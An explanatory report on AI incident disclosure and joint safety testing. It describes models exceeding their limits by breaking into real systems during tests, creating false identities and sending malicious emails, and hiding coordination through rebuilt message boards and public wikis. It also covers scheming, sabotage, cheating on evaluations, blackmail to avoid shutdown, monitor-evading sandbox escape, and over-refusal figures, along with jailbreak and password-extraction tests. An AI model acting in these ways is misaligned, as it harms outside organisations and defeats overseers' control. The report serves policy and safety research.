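Most of the delay in reporting incidents came before anyone noticed them. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, but only six days to publish the three incidents it found in July. AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* explains that AISI noticed its incident within three days because its security team detected unusual data transfers. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

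Google is the main exception. It had known about the break-ins since the end of July, according to the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), so it waited about seven weeks before confirming them. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks these incidents on his blog. Google's explanation was that its models had done no harm and had stopped as soon as they recognised that the systems were real. Gemini also reportedly took no information from the systems, according to Kerns (2026) in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

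This may be a fair reason not to alarm the public, but it is a poor reason not to warn other developers. They would have wanted to know that the same supplier's tests had put a fourth company's models online, and they might also have learned something from a model that stopped.

Press attention also influenced when Meta disclosed its incident. The company confirmed it as The Information, a technology news site, was reporting on it. Meta told Fortune (2026) that it would publish a full retrospective after investigating.

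The table is probably incomplete. Outside researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a software library service, in May and had used public wikis to exchange messages. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported activity by OpenAI agents on its sites, including edits that apparently began on 12 May.

### Could an earlier warning have prevented later cases?

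OpenAI's public report of an incident on 21 July led to other incidents being discovered. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found its first three incidents by the next day, and told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular then told OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, about another incident involving OpenAI's own models. Anthropic found incidents quickly once it knew what to look for, which suggests that an earlier warning would also have led to quick discoveries.

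The first of at least three earlier opportunities came in January, when a Claude model broke into a real system during one of Irregular's tests. If Anthropic had noticed and told Irregular, Irregular could have checked its test machines and might have prevented the cases from April onwards, including Google's. But nobody noticed, so a sharing agreement would not have helped. Even if Anthropic had noticed, it could have called Irregular, the shared supplier, without needing a pool of competitors.

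The second opportunity came in late May. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They removed the agents' message board without understanding it, and the tests resumed. Agents rebuilt the board by 8 July and soon broke into Hugging Face. A warning in May might have led other developers to check their tests two months sooner, but OpenAI itself had the most to gain, by passing the information on internally.

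The third opportunity lasted less than a day. By Friday 24 July Anthropic knew that three of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had attacked real systems during tests. On Saturday AISI began a test of Mythos 5 with live internet access and some safeguards turned off. The model created false identities and sent malicious emails to real software developers. In 122 attempts, AISI found 19 cases of unauthorised activity, two of them by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A short alert on Friday could have given AISI a reason to restrict the models' internet access or watch them more closely.

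A warning might not have changed AISI's plans, though. OpenAI's public announcement had come out four days before the test began. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access to make the test realistic, so a warning about accidental access might have seemed irrelevant. A useful warning would have described both how the models got online and how they behaved once there.

We can't tell from these dates what the companies said to each other in private. All four developers belong to the Forum, and one may have warned another before going public. But Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its review. Another article in Fortune (2026) reports that in late July, AI executives were also publicly asking OpenAI for more details. If companies were sharing useful details through the Forum's private channel by then, those details had not reached everyone who wanted them.

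### One supplier with four customers

Irregular was in some ways better placed than any developer to spot the pattern because it ran similar tests for at least four competitors, much as a cooperative group's data centre receives records from many hospitals. Irregular estimates in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that the problem affected fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's figure is six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Pooling test results should make such rare events easier to find.

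But Irregular worked for each customer separately and had reasons to protect their confidentiality. In August it declined to tell a reporter whether other clients were affected, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google already knew about its own case by then. Irregular later said it had waited to publish its account until all relevant customers had commented publicly. Google's case was still secret at that point, perhaps because the account dealt mainly with a different incident.

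Developers' contracts with evaluators could require an evaluator that finds a fault in a shared test to warn every customer using it. The evaluator would not have to name the customer whose test revealed the fault.

### OpenAI's deadlines and a proposed exchange

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October, and announced a new procedure for future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the procedure, in which any employee can flag a suspected incident and safety and alignment teams assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which usually involve other companies, take longer. Employees who think the company is wrong not to disclose an incident can appeal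 to senior leaders.

Twelve business days is about 16 calendar days, close to the usual 15-day limit for reporting serious drug reactions. But the limit for drugs is shorter in the most serious cases, while OpenAI's procedure is slowest for complicated incidents that affect other companies, which may be the ones other developers most need to hear about. OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, and a firm deadline for that notice would solve much of the problem of delay.

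Anthropic's experience shows why the initial notice should be separate from the full analysis. In July it described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had concluded that the models acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their targets were real. It regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The July report was still useful, because other developers could check their internet connections without knowing why the models had attacked.

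Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that there was no industry-wide framework with explicit standards for disclosure. One proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which a group of more than 120 technology organisations announced on 4 August. Under the draft principles described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organisations promptly and analyse cases together without assigning blame. No single company would control the findings, and the exchange could publish tests and recommended settings for anyone to use.

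SAFE would be broader than the Forum's agreement and would explicitly cover near misses. Jacob Krell, a security specialist whom Muncaster quotes, expected near-miss reports to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it. Krell also pointed out that ordinary systems for reporting software flaws suit AI agents badly, because there may be no specific flaw to patch. But SAFE was only a proposal in August, and its use would be limited unless the leading developers contributed their own cases.

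### What the law requires

Some US politicians want disclosure to be compulsory. A letter about Meta's incident, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), calls for federal testing standards and disclosure requirements for frontier models. State and European laws already require developers to make some reports, but mainly to governments.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Do other developers see it? |
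|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury after tampering with a model or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophe; some kinds of dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Only in anonymised yearly summaries, from 2027 |
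| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A "critical safety incident", defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Not directly |
| The EU's AI Act | A serious incident, such as a death, serious harm to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not directly |

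Illinois has passed a law similar to those of the other two states, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require yearly independent audits of large developers, which might uncover incidents that a company missed or chose not to report.

Most of the 2026 incidents probably did not meet California's definition, since nobody died or was injured. OpenAI's Hugging Face case comes closest, because the agents got around the company's controls. But the law covers a model that deceives its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code is broader and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but it is less clear how this applies to research models that a company never releases.

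The laws would therefore do little to spread early warnings. A regulator could receive three similar reports and see a pattern, but none of these laws would require it to alert other developers in time to prevent a fourth case. Regulators could quickly send those developers a short version of each report with the company's name removed.

### What a shared report could contain

When Irregular published its findings, critics complained that it had left out basic facts. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, as saying that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". The post gave no dates or total number of incidents, named nobody as responsible for the fixes, and offered no way to check whether they had worked. AISI's report was better because it named the models, gave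 the number of incidents and the times of detection, and promised an independent review.

A standard incident report could start from the adverse-event form used in cancer trials. The table applies that form to the three incidents Anthropic found in July.

| Field in an AI incident report | Equivalent in a cancer trial | Anthropic's July cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model, version and active safeguards | Drug, dose and other treatments | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model, without the usual safeguards against misuse |
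| Setting and supplier | Trial and hospital | Cybersecurity tests built by Irregular |
| What happened, in general terms | Description of the reaction | Models reached the internet and broke into three organisations' systems |
| Severity | Grade 1 to 5 | Grade 3 |
| Frequency | Patients affected, out of those treated | 6 of 141,006 runs |
| Dates | When the reaction began and when doctors noticed it | From April; noticed 23–24 July |
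| Suspected cause | Whether the drug may be responsible | Mistaken internet access; models' behaviour under review |
| Effect on others | What happened to the patient | Three organisations affected, two of them reached by 30 July |
| Action taken, and what others should check | Changes to treatment and notices to other hospitals | Cybersecurity tests stopped; check whether test machines can reach the internet |

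Developers would need to agree on what each severity grade means. Grade 1 could mean that a model tried to cross a boundary and failed, and grade 2 that it succeeded but affected nobody outside the test. Grade 3 could cover unauthorised access to an outside system, grade 4 serious damage or danger to life, and grade 5 a death. Google's incidents would be grade 3 on this scale, even though Google judged that they had caused no harm. If developers had to notify each other of every grade 3 incident, Google could not have kept its cases to itself for seven weeks.

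The frequency of incidents also matters. Six bad runs in 141,006 is a different problem from 19 in 122, though the tests differed too much to compare directly. If developers left out the total number of runs, one that searched its records thoroughly would look worse than one that barely checked them.

### Liability, reputation and security

A report that a model broke into someone's computer could become evidence in a lawsuit or a criminal case. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. It is unclear how computer-misuse laws apply to a company whose model attacks somebody by mistake, so lawyers have good reason to advise against sharing such reports.

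Legislators could bar courts and regulators from using a shared report against the company that wrote it, while still letting them obtain the original records and punish the underlying conduct. Victims could still sue, and the company would gain nothing by hiding the incident from other developers. Meserole has asked the US government for narrower help, including guidance on when the government might have to publish information that companies give it voluntarily.

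Companies also worry about their reputations. Removing names from reports would help only a little, because there are so few frontier developers that competitors could often guess who had sent each one. Google decided not to disclose its incidents, but they became public before long, and much of the coverage was about that decision. When OpenAI published its report, by contrast, Anthropic publicly commended it.

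Security is a more serious concern. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software, and a detailed report could have helped criminals exploit those flaws before the companies fixed them. Developers should first give such details only to the company that can fix the flaw, as OpenAI did when it notified JFrog, which makes one of the programs its agents had exploited. Other developers would usually need only general information, such as advice to check whether their test machines can reach the internet, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

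Sometimes they would need more, especially to understand why a model had behaved as it did. Anthropic published the full record of one Mythos 5 run with light redactions, but initially held back the others to protect the organisations involved. Irregular recommends that companies agree in advance on rules for sharing such records. Otherwise their lawyers would have to negotiate access during an emergency, when even a day's delay could matter.

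As in cancer trials, too many reports could make the important ones easy to miss. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, its first scan flagged 9.2 million for a closer look, and the second scan found no new incidents as serious as the four the company already knew about. Developers could send an immediate alert for incidents of grade 3 and above and combine the lower grades in a monthly summary, rather than passing on everything a scan flags. A near miss would still need an immediate alert if it came from a test or supplier that other developers were using.

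## What has been found when developers test each other's models?

Developers can learn from an incident report what has already gone wrong at another company. By testing each other's models, they might find the same faults before those faults cause harm. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in June and July 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models. The exercise confirmed weaknesses that OpenAI already knew about and exposed faults in the tests. The companies discussed a further agreement in 2026, but they do not appear to have run another joint exercise by December.

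### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Of these, o3, o4-mini and both Claude models can reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each company also compared the results with those of its own models.

OpenAI (2025) accessed Claude through a public API, which lets a customer's software send prompts to a model and receive its answers. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic left out OpenAI's o3-pro model because it did not work with the API that best suited Anthropic's tools.

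Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model, which can include filters that block a dangerous request before the model receives it. With every filter in place, the testers might have learned more about the filters than about the models. The results therefore show how the models themselves tended to behave, rather than what an ordinary customer could have got them to do.

### OpenAI's tests of Claude

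OpenAI ran several kinds of test on the two Claude models and on its own four.

| Test | How it worked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Simulated users tried to extract a password hidden in the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaking | OpenAI disguised each of 60 forbidden requests in about 20 ways | The reasoning models resisted well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse |
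| Maths tutor | Simulated students tried to talk a tutor into giving away the answer | o3, o4-mini and Sonnet 4 without reasoning did well; Opus 4 did much worse than Sonnet 4 |
| Factual questions | Models answered from memory, without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors |
| Scheming | Models faced 13 scenarios that tempted them to cheat or lie, 100 times each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning than without it |

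The refusal figure attracted attention, but it is hard to say which company's models did better. On short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers. Suppose two models are each right half the time when they answer. If one refuses 70 of 100 questions and the other answers all of them, the first gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and the second gives 50 of each. The first model is safer for people who won't check its answers, but people who do check would find the second more useful.

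But Claude did not always refuse when it didn't know the answer. Sonnet 4 refused 81% of questions about music and got only a quarter of the rest right. The test also understated how well all the models would do in ordinary use, because they answer this kind of question extremely well when they can search the web.

In the jailbreak test, an automatic grader initially scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals, but it often marked a response as a failure when the model declined more subtly or steered the user towards something harmless. It made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

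The scoring method would have magnified these mistakes, because it counted only the tenth of responses graded most harmful. Suppose a model gives 1,200 answers, all safe, and the grader wrongly marks 3% of them as harmful. Those 36 answers would make up 30% of the worst 120, so the model would score about 70% despite never failing. A company that tests only its own models can easily miss such errors if its grader is adapted to the way those models refuse.

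The tutor test showed that models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. Sonnet 4 usually resisted appeals to outside authority or sympathy but was more likely to act as if its rules had changed during the conversation. o3 showed the reverse pattern. Testers who had collected attacks only from their work on o3 could have missed some of Sonnet 4's main weaknesses. The most effective prompt, a calm, ordinary request from someone who claimed a professional reason for asking, worked on six of the seven model versions. None of them fell for far-fetched stories about prizes and secret missions.

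OpenAI designed the scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. OpenAI reported each model's average scheming rate but warned that one scenario could dominate it. A model that always schemed in one of the 13 scenarios and never in the rest would average 7.7%, as could a model that schemed occasionally in all of them. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model never schemed, or did so less than 5% or 50% of the time.

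Almost all the scenarios came from searches for failures in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which should have made the test easier for Claude. But the two companies' models schemed at almost the same rate, so Claude might have schemed more often than OpenAI's models if the scenarios had been designed around its weaknesses. The models also sometimes realised they were in a test, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

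When o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote that in its reasoning, which would help someone monitoring it. Opus 4's written reasoning often avoided words associated with lying, even when the model went on to mislead.

### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, describes three methods. Claude-based agents held thousands of conversations with the models in unusual settings. Researchers also built scenarios by hand in which a model could choose to do something harmful, such as leaking documents. Finally, an AI investigator examined each model 50 times, in sessions of about 100 turns.

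The models differed most clearly in how they handled misuse. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with simulated requests about making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little persuasion. Opus 4 resisted more but sometimes helped, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3.

All the models showed some sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Some supported the delusions of simulated users who seemed paranoid. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often, usually after first pushing back. Every model would attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the scenario gave it a strong motive and a clear opportunity.

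Anthropic also tested whether models could secretly sabotage a task. The Claude models succeeded more often, but mainly because they were better at long tasks in general. o4-mini was relatively good at sabotage given its general ability. Comparing only raw success rates would have overstated the Claude models' particular skill at sabotage.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested different kinds of refusal, so their results only seem to contradict each other. OpenAI asked factual questions that a model might not be able to answer correctly, and found that Claude refused far more often than o3. Anthropic used extreme cases that a model might wrongly treat as dangerous, and found that o3 had the highest rate of inappropriate refusals, at about 4%, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. A single "refusal rate" for each model would be misleading, because a model that often declines factual questions can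 still rarely refuse risky requests, or the reverse.

Anthropic said it was not acutely concerned about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of these models. It was somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in all of them except o3.

### What the companies learned

Both companies published results that favoured their competitor. Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The drug industry's record would lead us to expect less candour. It probably helped that the results were already losing commercial importance. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time it published, and SQ Magazine notes that the tests came before Claude Opus 4.1.

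Anthropic's tests found fairly little that surprised OpenAI. OpenAI said the weaknesses generally matched its existing research priorities, including sycophancy and help with misuse, but it valued some scenarios outside its usual tests, such as those involving spirituality, whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour. An outside result that confirms what a company already believes can still be useful, because customers and regulators have less reason to doubt it than the company's own results.

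The lessons about testing may have been more important. OpenAI saw how often its grader misjudged another company's models, and Anthropic found that some of its tools did not suit OpenAI's systems. OpenAI found the tests straightforward to run overall, but concluded that more standard testing software would make future exercises easier. Anthropic stressed that more people need to design scenarios, since "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". It published some of its test materials so that other researchers could use them without negotiating a partnership.

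### The deal that fell through

The companies later tried to make the arrangement more formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported in September 2026 that they had come close to an agreement before that year's run of security incidents. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* gives the proposed terms, citing The Information. The agreement would have been legally binding. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

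*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the plan reached the contracts stage before it collapsed. Ehsan sees in its failure "a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape". That seems too strong, because the same two companies completed a voluntary exercise in 2025. A binding contract may be harder to agree on than a one-off pilot, since it has to settle in advance what happens when something goes wrong.

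Even if the companies had signed, the tests might not have prevented the incidents of 2026. One of the models in Anthropic's July cases was a research model, which the proposed terms would have excluded. The models also broke into real systems partly because of how companies had set up their own tests. A competitor sending prompts through an API would not have seen the faulty network connection.

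In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, said the work had been going on for several weeks, Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet* reported. The public accounts of it don't describe any joint test of models.

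Developers can test competitors' released models without a partnership. In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on at least 14 models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The researchers looked for models that helped users do harm and for models that pursued their own aims against a user's instructions. The study covered more companies than the 2025 exercise, but it did not include competitors' tests of Anthropic's models, so it could not reveal blind spots in Anthropic's methods.

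### Two governments test o1

Before the companies ran their joint test, two government institutes had run one. The US AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart, AISI, tested OpenAI's o1 before the model's release on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes tests of o1's skills in computer security, biology and software development. The institutes compared o1 with two earlier OpenAI models and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave OpenAI their findings before the release and published a summary 13 days after it.

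| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public computer security challenges | 45% solved | 35% solved |
| UK: beginner-level computer security challenges, from a set of 47 | 36% solved | 46% solved |
| US: improving other AI models (100% is the best improvement by humans) | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 50% solved | 67% solved |
| UK: general reasoning | 57% solved | 58% solved |

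The American institute found o1 better at computer security than any comparison model, while the British institute found it worse than the best one. Both could be right, because they used different challenges. In the American tests, o1 led by only four challenges out of 40, and much of that lead came from cryptography. NIST warned that small differences might be due to chance.

The American and British tests were joint mainly because the teams had access to the same model and published together. Hospitals in a cooperative group would all have followed one protocol. The separate tests covered more than a single protocol would have, but when their results disagreed, nobody could tell how much of the disagreement came from the challenges and how much from the testers.

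Testing was also difficult because the version of o1 that the institutes received often had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers changed their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but NIST acknowledged that a better-adapted version might have scored higher. The institutes also had little time and called their findings preliminary. Unlike the 2025 exchange, the exercise gave OpenAI an outside view before release, but it provided only weak evidence about the limits of o1's abilities.

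### Public competitions

In the two competitions organised by Gray Swan AI and others, outsiders attacked models from many developers under common rules, and about one in 30 attempts succeeded. That rate is a poor estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use, because the participants were trying to make them fail. It also depends on the participants' skill and on how often they submitted variations of the same attack. The competitions are more useful for comparing models, especially when organisers rerun a fixed set of attacks on every model, as they did after both competitions.

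A competition also brings in far more people than a company could assign to test a competitor's model. OpenAI and Anthropic each relied on their own staff's ideas, while almost 2,000 people took part in the first competition. But participants look for whatever the rules reward. They are unlikely to notice that a model gradually becomes too agreeable, as Anthropic found in long conversations, or that it lies about an impossible task when nobody is attacking it. Developers would therefore need both kinds of testing.

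### Why joint testing is difficult

Developers generally forbid competitors to train models on their models' answers, but a thorough safety test produces thousands of answers. Around the time of the 2025 exercise, Anthropic restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over alleged breaches of its terms of service. Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the exercise, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. Still, a company that sees only a large number of unusual prompts could find it hard to tell a safety test from an attempt to copy its model.

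The 2026 draft's promise not to keep data would reduce this worry but make grading mistakes harder to find. OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by rereading the answers. If a tester deletes them, nobody can later check a disputed result, just as auditors could not have checked a hospital that had destroyed its patients' records. A third party could keep the answers under seal, or the company that made the model could keep them and let the tester reread them.

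Testing a model through an API exposes private tests to the model's developer, because every prompt passes through that company's computers. The company could then train its next model on those prompts, even by accident, and the model would pass the test without necessarily being any safer. In the o1 exercise, AISI used 32 private computer security challenges alongside 15 public ones. Public challenges let others check the work, but a model may have been trained on them. A network of developers would need to keep some tests private and replace them regularly.

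When testers find a successful attack, the model's maker learns what to fix, but the testers also learn how to break a competitor's product, and the details could help other attackers. As with incident reports, testers can give the working details only to the maker and a general warning to other developers, but they need to agree in advance on when to share private findings.

Developers can be less skilled at testing another company's models than their own. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that went against OpenAI's recommendations for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some tests relied on writing the beginning of a model's answer for it, which OpenAI's API did not let outsiders do.

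OpenAI faced the opposite problem in the tutor test. Its own models accept a separate "developer message", which lets a company that builds on the model give it instructions. Claude had no equivalent, so OpenAI left this message out of the main comparison to keep it fair. When OpenAI included it, o3 scored above 98% and GPT-4.1 above 75%. The main comparison therefore left out a protection that OpenAI's customers could use.

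A tester who is unfamiliar with a model and doesn't know how to get the best from it will probably underestimate its dangerous abilities. The tester may also overestimate its tendency to misbehave by leaving out instructions or safeguards that customers normally use. The model's maker could supply its recommended settings, and the tester could run each test with and without them. The maker should not choose the settings alone, because it could pick ones that make the model refuse anything that looks like a test.

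An outside evaluator can reduce suspicion between competitors, but it adds another organisation that may misunderstand the test plan. A source told Axios that OpenAI's incident with Irregular happened partly because the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests with internet access (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). A written protocol should therefore state what a model can connect to, who watches it and who can stop the test.

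### Three ways to organise joint red-teaming

Developers could test each other's models directly, form a shared team or use a neutral host. The choice would affect who sees the tests and the weaknesses they reveal.

| | Reciprocal testing | Shared team | Neutral host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Each company tests the other's models | Staff from several companies test all the models together | An institute or company that does not compete with the developers |
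| What it reveals best | Blind spots in each company's methods | Flaws that several companies' models share | Differences between many models under the same conditions |
| Who sees private tests | The tester, and the maker if the tests run on its computers | Everyone on the team | The host, and the maker if the tests run on its computers |
| Who learns of a weakness | The tester and the maker | Everyone on the team, and perhaps their employers | The host and the maker, then anyone the rules allow |
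| Main danger | A competitor exploits what it finds | Staff take secrets back to their employers | One mistake by the host affects every developer |
| Closest example | OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 | None found among frontier developers | The public competitions |

Reciprocal testing is the easiest arrangement to start because it takes only two willing companies, but it becomes cumbersome as more join. If all six members of the Frontier Model Forum tested each other, they would need 15 pairwise agreements (compared with six if they used a single host), and each company would have to learn to use five competitors' systems.

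A shared team could handle unequal skill best, because someone on it would know each model well. It would also carry the greatest risk to confidentiality, because an engineer who learns how to break a competitor's model will still know the method after returning to work. The team could reduce this risk by having its members work on general methods and by keeping working attacks in a system that nobody can copy from, but its members would still learn a lot.

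A neutral host could combine results without telling each company everything about the others. For example, it could tell a developer that three other models had failed the same test without naming them or revealing the prompts that caused the failures. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. That body might eventually take on this role. But a host needs enough access and expertise to test the models properly, and the short time allowed for the o1 tests shows how much it depends on the developers.

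Developers could begin with a much smaller scheme than these, modelled on central review. Each company could test its own models and send the host a random sample of 200 answers with the automatic grades removed. People from several companies would grade them without knowing which model wrote each one. If a company's automatic grader was wrong 10% of the time, the reviewers would usually estimate its error rate at between about 6% and 14%. They might still recognise a model by its style, and they could not find dangers that the original tests had missed. But they would have caught the kind of grading error that made Claude look worse than o3, without any company having to let a competitor attack its models.

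## Can developers agree on common safety evaluations?

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published scores for how well their latest models could break into computers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.5% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%, but on different tests, so the scores don't show that the models were equally dangerous. Developers could make such scores comparable by agreeing on some shared tests and on what to report about them. Keeping the tests useful would be harder, because models improve quickly and increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

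### Why similar scores can mean different things

Both companies used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must get past a computer's defences and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, while OpenAI chose its own. If OpenAI's challenges were harder, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was probably the more capable model, but nobody could tell from the scores alone.

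The number of attempts also affects the score. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI had allowed 12 attempts in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the safety report released with the model. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 72% chance in 12. Each company also wrote its own prompts and supplied its own software tools.

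Scores from a single company are easier to compare, so the rise on OpenAI's challenges from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% three months later probably reflects a real increase in ability.

Testers can also get different results from the same test, depending on which runs they count. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes a test in which AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

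But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, and AISI left those runs out. If we count every run, its escape rate falls from 45% to about 16%. An earlier model that never refused and escaped 14% of the time would then look almost as dangerous. The 45% figure is better for judging what the model can do, and the 16% figure for judging what it tends to do when told to escape. Comparing two developers' results would be misleading if one left out refusals and the other counted them.

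AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. A developer that tested the finished product with its safeguards on could honestly report a much lower rate.

Cheating is another problem for graders. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. In a hacking test, a model might find a stored copy of the answer instead of breaking into the target computer. One grader would record a success, while another would throw the run out as weak evidence of hacking skill. Developers need to agree in writing on how to score such cases before they see any results, just as the doctors in AALL1731 chose disease-free survival as their main measure in advance.

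### Governments test the same models

An international network of government AI safety institutes has gone furthest in measuring how much these choices matter. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download the model, so no team needed a developer to give it access. The tests covered general knowledge, answering from a given text without making things up, and performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results, as did differences in how the teams optimised the model to run on their computers, so an agreement to "use the same test" would be too vague.

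The nine participants in the second exercise, in early 2025, were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both people and a language model graded the answers.

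The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and so did the automatic grader. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts in two languages, but the grader catches 90% of them in the first language and 60% in the second. The reported rates would be 4.5% and 3%, and the model would look safer in the language where the grader was worse. OpenAI's grader made a similar error when it misclassified Claude's refusals. A common protocol would need people to check the grader separately for each language and each developer's models.

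A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on computer security. The participants mainly studied how to run such tests, because an agent's results depend on its tools, time limit and simulated environment as well as on what it writes.

Government institutes ran all three exercises, so the exercises show that independent teams can follow a common plan, but not whether competing developers with products to protect would.

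### A public grade for chatbots

Competing companies have already accepted a common test for more ordinary harms. MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It has 24,000 prompts covering 12 hazards, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons publishes half the prompts for practice and keeps the rest secret for the official test. Automatic graders check whether each answer violates a written standard.

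A model's grade depends mostly on how it compares with a reference system, which MLCommons built from smaller models that anyone can download.

| Grade | Answers that break the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times the reference rate |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times the reference rate |
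| Poor | More than three times the reference rate |

In the first results from the MLCommons consortium, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was graded "very good" and GPT-4o "good". Customers could compare these grades because one organisation had asked both models the same kinds of question and marked the answers in the same way. But the grades are relative to a reference system, so if MLCommons switches to a safer one, a model can drop a grade without getting any worse. MLCommons therefore has to say which version of the reference system it used.

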